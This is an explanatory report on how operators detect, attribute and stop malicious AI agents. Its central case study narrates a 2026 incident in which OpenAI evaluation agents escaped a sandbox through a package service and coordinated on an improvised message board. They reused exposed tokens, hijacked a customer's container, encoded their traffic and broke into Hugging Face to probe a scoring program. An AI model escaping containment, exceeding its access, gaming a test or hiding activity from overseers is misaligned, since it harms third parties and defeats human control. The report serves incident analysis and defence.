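Different people can take the first four steps at the same time. The order also depends on the harm. If a thief is spending thousands of dollars an hour on the model, responders should disable the model key first. They should start disabling a Google key early because the change takes effect after a delay.

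Asking the cloud company to close the whole account would be simpler, but it could lock the consultant out of the logs and would stop any legitimate program in the same account. Most people who use an AI travel agent couldn't carry out these steps, so the agent's provider would need to offer a single control that does most of them.

### Banned customers who return

A ban closes an account, but the customer can open another one or go to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. The operator of the chikungunya research platform also returned to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban.

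The effect of a ban depends on how quickly it comes and how much a new account costs. Suppose a fraudulent account earns $50 a day and costs $20 to replace. If the provider takes a week to close it, the fraudster pays $20 to earn $350. Closing it within eight hours limits its earnings to about $17, so the fraudster loses money. Identity checks help by raising the cost of a new account, even if they don't keep every fraudster out.

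The clues that link one customer's accounts can also identify a banned customer who returns. A careful customer will change cards and devices but may reuse an agent's standard instructions, because they are long and tedious to rewrite. A partial match may point to an innocent colleague of the banned customer, so it is a better reason for an identity check than for another ban.

Agents that don't have to identify a principal can return even more easily. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. With an average of 88 agents per person, banning agents one at a time would achieve little.

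### What operators tell each other

A competitor can refuse a banned customer only if it hears about the ban and recognises the customer. Security teams pass much of this information directly to each other, as when OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan campaign. Industry groups provide more regular channels. Banks and other sectors have information sharing and analysis centres, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies also publish reports that anyone can use.

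The usual indicators are email addresses, IP addresses, website names and the hashes of malicious files. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how an email address helped. Security companies had reported on phishing by hacking groups, and OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an address reportedly used to send the phishing messages. Operators can also divide the response, as when OpenAI banned the accounts behind the ScopeCreep malware and its partners took down the malicious code repository.

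IP addresses and file hashes are the easiest indicators to share, but an attacker can change either in minutes. A description of the attacker's methods stays useful for longer, but other companies need skilled staff to search for those methods in their own logs.

Privacy law limits what companies can share. Email and IP addresses can be personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but companies may share only what they need to, and stricter rules cover data about criminal offences. A company can easily justify sharing the hash of a malicious file but would need a much stronger reason to share a customer's conversations.

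Competition law bars rivals from using these channels to coordinate prices, and an agreement to refuse the same customers could amount to an illegal boycott. It is safer for them to share evidence and each decide separately whom to refuse. That also reduces the risk that one company's false positive shuts an honest customer out of every service.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share cyber threat indicators and remove personal information unrelated to the threat. But Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in late 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily. Because the law deals with cybersecurity, it also may not cover information about an agent that commits ordinary fraud.

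### An open-weight model on several hosts

An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no model key for a provider to revoke. If copies of it run at several hosting companies, each company can stop only the copies on its own machines.

Suppose ten companies each host one copy of an agent, and each has a 90 percent chance of stopping its copy in time. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At least one copy would survive about two times in three, and it or its owner could then reinstall the others. Companies would do better to find as many copies as they can and stop them together. They can also find and cut off something that all the copies need, such as a server that sends them instructions or a wallet that pays for the machines, which could disable copies that nobody has found.

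*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system as relatively straightforward if it runs only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, finding every copy could be effectively impossible. Owners may not know their computers are running it, and an internet provider that cuts off an infected computer may cut off the whole household.

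*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that the response should be proportionate to the severity of the incident. For the most serious class of incident, the response includes shutting down networks and denying access to compute. These measures would also disrupt honest users, and no operator could carry them out alone. Reid and colleagues find that operators have no forum for planning a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered one.

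### Where operators get the power to act

Most of an operator's power over its customers comes from its terms of service, which typically let it suspend an account for abuse or to protect its systems without a court order. Those terms don't cover the attacker's accounts with other operators. An airline can block an agent that attacks its website, but it can't lawfully break into the machine running the agent to stop it. Some websites also enforce their terms against agents that aren't malicious in the sense used here, as in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent.

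A court order can reach further than a suspension. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to get around the safeguards on its AI services, and an American court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Such orders take longer than a suspension, and enforcing them abroad requires help from other countries. Police can also seize equipment and arrest people. In the United States, they can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, with one extension, while they seek an order to read them. An operator that refers a case early may therefore save evidence even if the investigation takes years.

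The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 also imposes duties on companies that store content for customers, including cloud companies. Under its notice-and-action rules, they must let anyone report illegal content, decide on each report promptly, and give the customer reasons for any restriction. A company that ignores a clear report can lose its protection from liability. Companies must also tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Larger platforms that publish users' content must suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal material, after warning them, and must offer a way to appeal. The Act does not require companies to monitor everything they store.

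The rules fit malicious skills better than malicious agents. A user can report a skill's page and the marketplace can remove it. If an agent tries to guess bank customers' passwords, there may be no content to remove. It is also unclear whether a model API counts as storing content for its customers.

The act's trader-identification rules apply to marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses. Before a business can sell there, the marketplace must collect the business's name, address, contact details, payment account and proof of identity, and make reasonable efforts to check them. It must suspend a seller who doesn't correct false information. This could expose a fraudster who sells skills under an invented company name. But small marketplaces are exempt, and someone who gives skills away is probably not a trader, so the rules would probably not have required ClawHub to identify the people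 who uploaded its free malicious skills.

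## How long detection and attribution took in the incidents of 2026

An operator can suspend an agent only after somebody notices it, and can contact its principal only after identifying them. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, both the victim and the company that ran the agents published detailed timelines, which show how long these steps can take.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents in an environment without internet access. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the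 tasks. They were rogue agents, since nobody had asked them to do this.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service.

### The dates

The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

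| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | First security alert at OpenAI; the evaluation continues |
| 5 July | Second alert; OpenAI takes the package service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
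| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

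These dates give several different delays.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First OpenAI alert to entry into Hugging Face | 14 days |
| Entry to last recovered action | 57 hours 36 minutes |
| Last recovered action to Hugging Face's disclosure | 3 days |
| Last recovered action to attribution | 7 days |
| Third OpenAI alert to attribution | About a day |

### What OpenAI's responders decided

The alert on 27 June was for port scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

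OpenAI had therefore found the cause two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it misjudged how serious it was. That is an easy mistake to make about port scanning in a test of hacking ability.

The agents kept using the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorized user and other signs that the agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the service's developer, JFrog. Despite this much stronger response, agents reached the internet by another route about 47 hours after OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July.

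OpenAI had closed one route without changing the tasks that had led agents to look for it. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. Someone who saw only a broken package service would naturally repair it and restart the tests.

OpenAI is now extending monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff who receive an urgent alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The events of 19 July suggest this could help. The alert came at 12:03, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come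 before the agents read the secrets.

The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders knew that the port scanning was real and which evaluation had caused it. If they had treated expected behaviour in a hacking test as a false positive, the evaluation would still have continued. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but gives no false-alarm rate. A post-mortem discussed by SANS, a security training organisation, recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that somebody be authorised in advance to shut it down. That would help with the problem in June, when staff had the facts but let the test continue.

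### The pace of the attack

The recovered actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, a period of 107 hours and 46 minutes. The average pace was therefore:

17,600 actions ÷ 107.8 hours = about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July, while they were looking for ways in, and 7,677 on 11 July, once they had found one. On 11 July they averaged one action every 11 seconds.

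Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Thousands of failures would have meant weeks of work for a human attacker, but they took the agents little effort, and a few successes were enough. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to administrative control across several clusters, or groups of connected machines, in under 13 hours. The last recovered action came about 46 hours after they first ran code there. Hugging Face would have had to respond more than three times as fast to keep them from gaining that control.

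Defenders can also detect failures, since a failed login or refused request usually leaves a record, but the volume of these records is itself a problem.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face's security tools produce more alerts than people can read, so the company uses a language model to sort them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with finding the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which was conclusive on its own.

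According to noze's account of the later timeline, several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals during the attack, but the company's systems did not rate them as critical enough or combine them in time. This is compatible with the earlier account if the triage connected the signals late. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that it recognised the attack on about 13 July. The agents had been inside since the early hours of Saturday 11 July.

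The weekend probably contributed to the delay. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's three alerts also fell on weekends, and its staff responded to each one. Weekend cover is necessary because agents don't stop working, but it only helps if the person on call receives an alert marked as urgent and is prepared to act on it.

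Hugging Face used AI again to investigate the attack. Its analysis agents reconstructed the timeline in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected, although the company had to use an open-weight model because commercial models refused the requests. The attackers had encoded much of their traffic, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered. The SANS post also warns that agents can unintentionally fabricate large amounts of evidence. It recommends rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean rather than trying to reconstruct every step of an attack, because the agents may have made up some of those steps.

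### Exposed credentials and a borrowed sandbox

On 10 July, one of the agents found 14 working access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site. The tokens could be used to upload material, so the agents didn't need to open their own accounts. The agent shared the tokens on the message board so that agents working on other tasks could use them too.

As with stolen API keys, anything the agents uploaded appeared to come from the tokens' owners. The agents then combined this access with flaws in the software that processed datasets. Hugging Face was responsible for repairing those flaws, and it could also have searched public datasets for exposed tokens and revoked them. GitHub and other code-hosting sites already search for exposed keys in this way. Revoking all 14 tokens might not have stopped the intrusion, since the agents had found other exposed tokens in May,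 but it would have slowed them down.

The agents also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The program accepted requests without a login, and the agents gained full control of the customer's container, the isolated space the program ran in. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents used the container as a base outside OpenAI, where they could store tools and send requests that appeared to come from a Modal customer.

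The sandbox that the agent used as a base made attribution harder during the attack but easier afterward. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on this sandbox. If the agent had wiped those logs, the count of 17,600 actions and the pace calculated from it would be much less certain.

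*Dead drops in public*, a security company's article in SC Media, describes further evidence in two public Hugging Face repositories, where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The company found the repositories through its monitoring during the incident and catalogued 544 objects, uploaded over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. The agents were using Hugging Face's own public service to move material out of its private systems. Blocking websites with bad reputations would not have caught this, because Hugging Face and the other public services the agents used have good reputations.

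### The week between containment and attribution

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not say which model had powered the agents, or whether the model was open-weight or hosted by a provider. It could still close the flaws, rebuild machines and replace the stolen credentials, because none of these steps required identifying the attacker.

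Stopping the agents at their source depended on attribution. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations were still running on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off access. That day, agents from another unreleased model found a signing key and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. If they had attacked another company instead, that company would have had no warning from Hugging Face's experience.

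OpenAI had already written to Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company yet had reason to think that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating the previous day's alert. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs much the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

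Three matching clues let the two companies settle in a day what neither had been able to work out alone. Hugging Face's public disclosure described the attacker's methods but listed no account names or servers that other companies could search for in their own logs. If the two companies had compared such a list when they spoke on 17 July, they might have saved three days. But victims have reasons to withhold details early on, because an attacker who learns what the investigators have found can change its methods.

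OpenAI disclosed its role the day after attribution, but it did not disclose the June alert and the decision to continue until it published its technical report on 26 August, 60 days after the alert. Earlier in August, 15 state attorneys general had written to the company asking for more details, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### Checking OpenAI's account

OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the events were reported, but it let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. According to Breached.Company, the two organisations worked on site without payment, and their report agrees with the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog on the technical evidence.

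METR's August report supports OpenAI's account that agents working on separate tasks had organised themselves. METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early press reports had wrongly described a single agent. Revoking one agent's access would have achieved little, since hundreds of others could have picked up its work from the message board.

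OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored the test worked. Either way, they were trying to get a good score without doing the tasks as intended. If METR is right, keeping test answers off the internet would remove only part of their motive.

METR and Redwood examined the agents' behaviour, so their work is weaker evidence about how OpenAI's staff responded. The account of the June decision comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. The report is fairly credible, because the company is unlikely to have invented a missed warning, but outsiders can't tell from it how much the responders knew or whether anyone argued for stopping.

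The timelines also differ on some details. Hugging Face dates the first command with full control of the borrowed sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Willison dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. These differences barely affect delays measured in days, but they matter when comparing individual steps by the hour.

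### What each mechanism would have changed

The intrusion is a hard test of the methods operators use to police ordinary customers, because the agents were never customers of the services they attacked. The table shows the most each method could plausibly have done.

| Mechanism | Most it could have done | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Help to explain the event | OpenAI would have passed, and the agents used other people's accounts |
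| Signed requests | Help to explain the event | The agents reached Hugging Face through someone else's sandbox |
| Tokens tied to a key | Block one route | The exposed tokens would have been useless without their owners' keys |
| Monitoring of model use | Prevent or shorten it | OpenAI had the agents' instructions, reasoning and actions |
| Chip-use measurements | Very little | OpenAI expected heavy use during the test |
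| Network alerts | Prevent or shorten it | They came two weeks before the breach, but staff let the test continue |

A customer check at Modal would have led investigators to the honest customer whose program the agents had taken over. That customer may hold useful logs, but the check could also have led Hugging Face to suspect them wrongly. The same applies to the 14 users whose tokens the agents found.

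Signing might have helped more if OpenAI's network had automatically signed everything that left it. The sandbox's logs would then have contained proof that some of the instructions came from OpenAI, and Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it recovered the logs. But there is no obvious reason to sign outgoing requests from an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The agents also sent some requests through relays, which could have removed the signatures.

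Monitoring how the models were used had by far the best chance of preventing the attack. OpenAI says that the classifiers it applies to customers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. In preliminary tests on records of agents involved in the intrusion, OpenAI's auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record. In another test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99 percent.

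OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked in July. It had a reason to remove the blocking, because a test can't measure a model's maximum ability if safeguards stop the model at the first exploit. But OpenAI could still have used a monitor that alerted people to attempts to reach computers outside the test without blocking them.

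Measurements of chip use would have shown heavy computing, which was expected in a test where OpenAI had deliberately given agents very large allowances. The network alerts were much more informative, as they were when ROME opened unauthorized connections at Alibaba.

### The Medicare, Anthropic and AISI cases

In other 2026 cases, outsiders took longer to find out. The Australian Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. Hugging Face, by comparison, learned who had attacked it nine days after the agents got in.

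Those two dates measure the time to notification, which combines delays that have different remedies. If whoever ran the agent took most of the 84 days to discover the access, better monitoring would help most. If they knew within a week and kept quiet, a deadline for telling victims would help more. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so almost all of the delay in that case came before then.

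Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest evaluations dated back to April, three to four months before the disclosure. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had developed the agents, ran them and operated the model. It held the instructions, outputs and account details in one place, without the usual separation between model provider and victim. The case suggests that having the records does not guarantee quick discovery if nobody expects a test to reach real targets.

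Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. As with malicious skills, taking the package down could not repair those systems, so the most important delay was the time until their owners learned about the package. A know-your-customer check at the registry might have identified the account's owner, while scanning the package before publication had some chance of preventing the harm.

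Attribution should be almost immediate when a testing body such as AISI runs agents on the live internet, because it knows which agents are its own. The important delays are then how long it takes to stop an agent that strays outside its task and to tell the owners of any system the agent has touched. A website's owner who sees a strange burst of requests can't tell a government test from an attack. A tester could help the owner find out sooner by signing its agents' requests and publishing a contact who can stop a run at any hour. The signature would have to come from equipment that the agent can't control, since the OpenAI agents escaped through a service that was supposed to contain them.

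## What policing costs legitimate users

A website owner who can't tell a government test from an attack will also struggle to tell which customers' agents are malicious. Most are not, so most of the people that even an accurate detector blocks have done nothing wrong. In the autumn of 2026, some banks and shops also began blocking agents whether or not they looked malicious.

### The arithmetic of rare events

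Suppose agents make 10 million visits to a group of websites, and 0.1 percent of these visits are malicious. A detector catches 95 percent of the malicious visits and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| Type of session | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Legitimate | 9,990,000 | 1% | 99,900 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 1.1% | 109,400 |

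Only 9,500 of the 109,400 flags, or 8.7 percent, are correct. Catching all 10,000 malicious sessions would raise that share to only 9.1 percent.

The false-positive rate matters much more. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 9,500 legitimate sessions:

9,500 ÷ 9,990,000 = about 0.095%

That is about one legitimate session in 1,050, instead of one in 100. For nine in ten flags to be right, the rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500.

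The result also depends on how common malicious sessions are. During a password-guessing attack, perhaps 10 percent of sessions on a bank's login page are malicious, and the same detector's flags would be right about 91 percent of the time. A website can therefore reasonably be stricter on its login page than on its public pages.

Small error rates add up for someone who uses an agent often. If the consultant's travel agent visits 100 websites a month and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping it, the chance of at least one wrong stop is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. At the lower rate of 0.095 percent, the chance is 9 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who use a VPN.

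#### Why a request for confirmation usually beats a ban

For each malicious session this detector stops, it also stops 10.5 legitimate ones. Blocking every flagged session is worthwhile only if a malicious session costs more than 10.5 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. If a wrong block costs a shop $20 in lost profit and goodwill, malicious sessions would have to cost it more than $210 each on average. Blocking might be worthwhile for a bank that could lose thousands of dollars on one transfer, but probably not for a news website.

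Asking the principal to confirm a flagged action makes mistakes much less disruptive, because most legitimate users lose only a few seconds. It also screens the flagged sessions a second time. Suppose 98 percent of the legitimate users confirm, and 20 percent of the malicious sessions also pass the check. That leaves 1,998 legitimate sessions and 7,600 malicious ones, so about 79 percent of the remaining flags are correct. Staff could review those 9,598 cases far more easily than the original 109,400.

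The drawback is that 1,900 malicious sessions get through. Asking the principal to confirm a purchase works best against hijacked and rogue agents, because the principal sees one they never requested. A principal who is a fraudster will confirm the fraud. The request also has to reach the principal by a route the agent doesn't control, such as the bank's phone app.

Shopify runs online shops for other businesses. Its checkout tools let an agent submit an order after the buyer confirms it, and hand control back to the buyer for any authentication, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

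### The blocks of autumn 2026

On 15 September, Cloudflare began blocking agents and AI-training crawlers by default on new websites' pages that display ads, while still allowing search crawlers (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*). Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare also planned to move existing free customers to these defaults unless they had changed their settings. Under the new defaults, the consultant's agent could still open an airline's booking page if it had no ads, but not a page of hotel reviews with ads.

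Five days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating the shop's conditions of use. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge, mentions similar reports from users of agents from xAI, OpenAI and Instinct.

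Banks also restricted agents in October. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, citing Axios, lists Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup among them. The head of Charles Schwab now expects a daily report on how many times the company has blocked an agent. According to Mother Jones, many banks still let some AI tools read account data but not move money.

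Other companies have restricted agents too. eBay prohibits agents from buying without its permission, and Yelp admits only those that pay for its data. It is less clear whether Delta Air Lines blocks agents. The Verge wrote that Delta was preventing agents from booking tickets, while Engadget reports only that the airline has no integration for them and did not confirm whether it deliberately blocks any. Users have complained that Cars.com and Amtrak stopped working with their agents, but those complaints don't show that either company chose to block them.

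Some blocks were false positives. Walmart is one of the shops that agreed to work with Muse, but its tests to check that visitors are human still interrupted the agent, which Walmart says it didn't intend. Zillow, a property website, admits that its defences against scraping (the automated copying of pages) sometimes block agents that it permits.

*If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) gives a rough measure of how common blocking is. Ginzburg's company, Encore AI, sent agents to more than 1,500 organisations in 25 industries. The agents identified themselves, read only public pages and never logged in. Even so, 26 percent blocked them. Only 1 percent offered customers a way to approve an agent for a limited task and later withdraw the approval.

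Encore sells AI agents to businesses, so it benefits if businesses worry about turning agents away. Its test also can't show how often real agents fail at logging in or buying. But Ginzburg's main criticism is a good one. He argues that current defences "filter for honesty rather than for risk", because an agent that announces itself gets blocked while one that uses a customer's password in an ordinary browser often gets through.

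### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Operators often give a security reason for a block that also protects their business. The table separates security reasons from business reasons as far as the reports allow.

| Operator | Security reason | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Agents use customers' passwords, and liability is unclear | Keeping control of how customers use the bank |
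| Amazon | Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store passwords | Its own shopping agent, its personalised pages and its ads |
| eBay and Delta | None reported | Control over who sells and books through them |
| Yelp | None reported | Licence fees |
| Cloudflare's defaults | None for the ad rule | Its customers' income from ads |
| Walmart and Zillow | Defences against unwanted bots | None in stopping agents they meant to admit |

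The banks have the best security case. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it was "not secure" for agents to log in with a customer's password and read the screen to transfer money. Banks told Axios that some agents had tried to do more than their users wanted, and that banks struggle to distinguish an agent a customer has authorized from one that has gone rogue. If money goes missing, it is unclear whether the customer, the bank or the agent's provider should pay. Barnum warned that customers who hand over their passwords could be responsible.

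Customers reply that the money is theirs and that checking bills is the kind of chore an agent should do. A bank can accept much of this argument without allowing customers to share their passwords. Mother Jones describes how Muse users can connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data to other services. Some give Plaid their password, while others approve the connection on the bank's website. With the second method, a bank could limit the connection to reading balances and withdraw it without making the customer change a password.

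Amazon's case is more mixed. It alleges that Muse scrapes account data and stores credentials. Meta says Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and has no access to their passwords or payment methods. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is mainly a commercial complaint, although customers might get worse recommendations.

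Amazon argues more generally that a shop should be free to decide whether to deal with an outside purchasing service, just as a restaurant can decide whether to work with a delivery app. That principle is reasonable, but Amazon's own Buy for Me feature buys products from other brands' websites. Amazon can consistently defend both the principle and the feature only if those brands can refuse too. Perplexity, which makes a rival shopping agent, told an appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

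Asking what would change an operator's mind helps identify why it restricts agents. Yelp admits any agent that pays, so its objection is about money. A bank that lets agents read balances but not make transfers is responding to risk. If Meta fixed the hidden identity and stored passwords that Amazon objects to, Amazon's decision on whether to admit Muse would show how much its other reasons matter.

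In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), researchers propose that websites publish a file stating what agents may do there. Agents that follow the file could shop or search within its limits, and the website could concentrate its defences on agents that break the rules. The researchers suspect that many agents would comply if they had the chance, as major search crawlers already do with a similar file. They concede that some websites won't want this arrangement. The file also can't settle whether a customer has a right to use an agent that the website has forbidden.

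### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has been fighting Perplexity over that question since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through the customer's own account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity then declined to send an identifying line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed to pause agent shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity broke the agreement.

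Amazon sued Perplexity under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

#### What each court decided

In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, continued access could break the law if a website had forbidden agents, even with the user's permission. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

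On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The court's reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, as described in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer, where the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions on where to click. The user's computer sends the request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

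Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's, since Perplexity's servers sent it instructions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address automatically, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. The court noted that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the CFAA applies to people. It treated the Assistant as a tool and decided that its user was the one who entered Amazon's site.

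The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon claimed that the Assistant might not choose the best product, but the court thought customers would blame the Assistant for that.

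#### What the ruling means for a user's consent

The appeals court decided who was entering the website. It did not hold that a user's consent overrides a website's ban. Even if the user is the one entering, Amazon can still forbid its customers to use agents, and the court said in a footnote that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore sue a customer for breach of contract or, more practically, close the customer's account.

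In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could incur legal liability without knowing it if they had to check whether they were allowed to visit each website. That could be worse for users than a lawsuit against Perplexity. Goldman accepts that websites need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

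The ruling is also narrow. It concerned a temporary order, not a final judgment, and the court said it was not creating a general law of AI agents. Cooley points out that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose provider's servers contact the website directly. The consultant's travel agent runs on its provider's servers, which contact the airline directly, so the provider can't assume that the ruling protects it.

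On 10 September, the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, citing evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads.

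For now, websites have to rely more on technical blocks and on their contracts with customers. Amazon doesn't need to go to court to block an agent it recognises. If an agent hides its identity, Amazon may struggle to use anti-hacking law against its maker, at least where the agent works through the user's computer. The ruling therefore gives makers another reason not to identify their agents.

### When safeguards refuse to help defenders

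Shoppers can usually do the task themselves if a website blocks their agent, but people investigating an attack may not be able to, because an agent can leave more evidence than they can read in time. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

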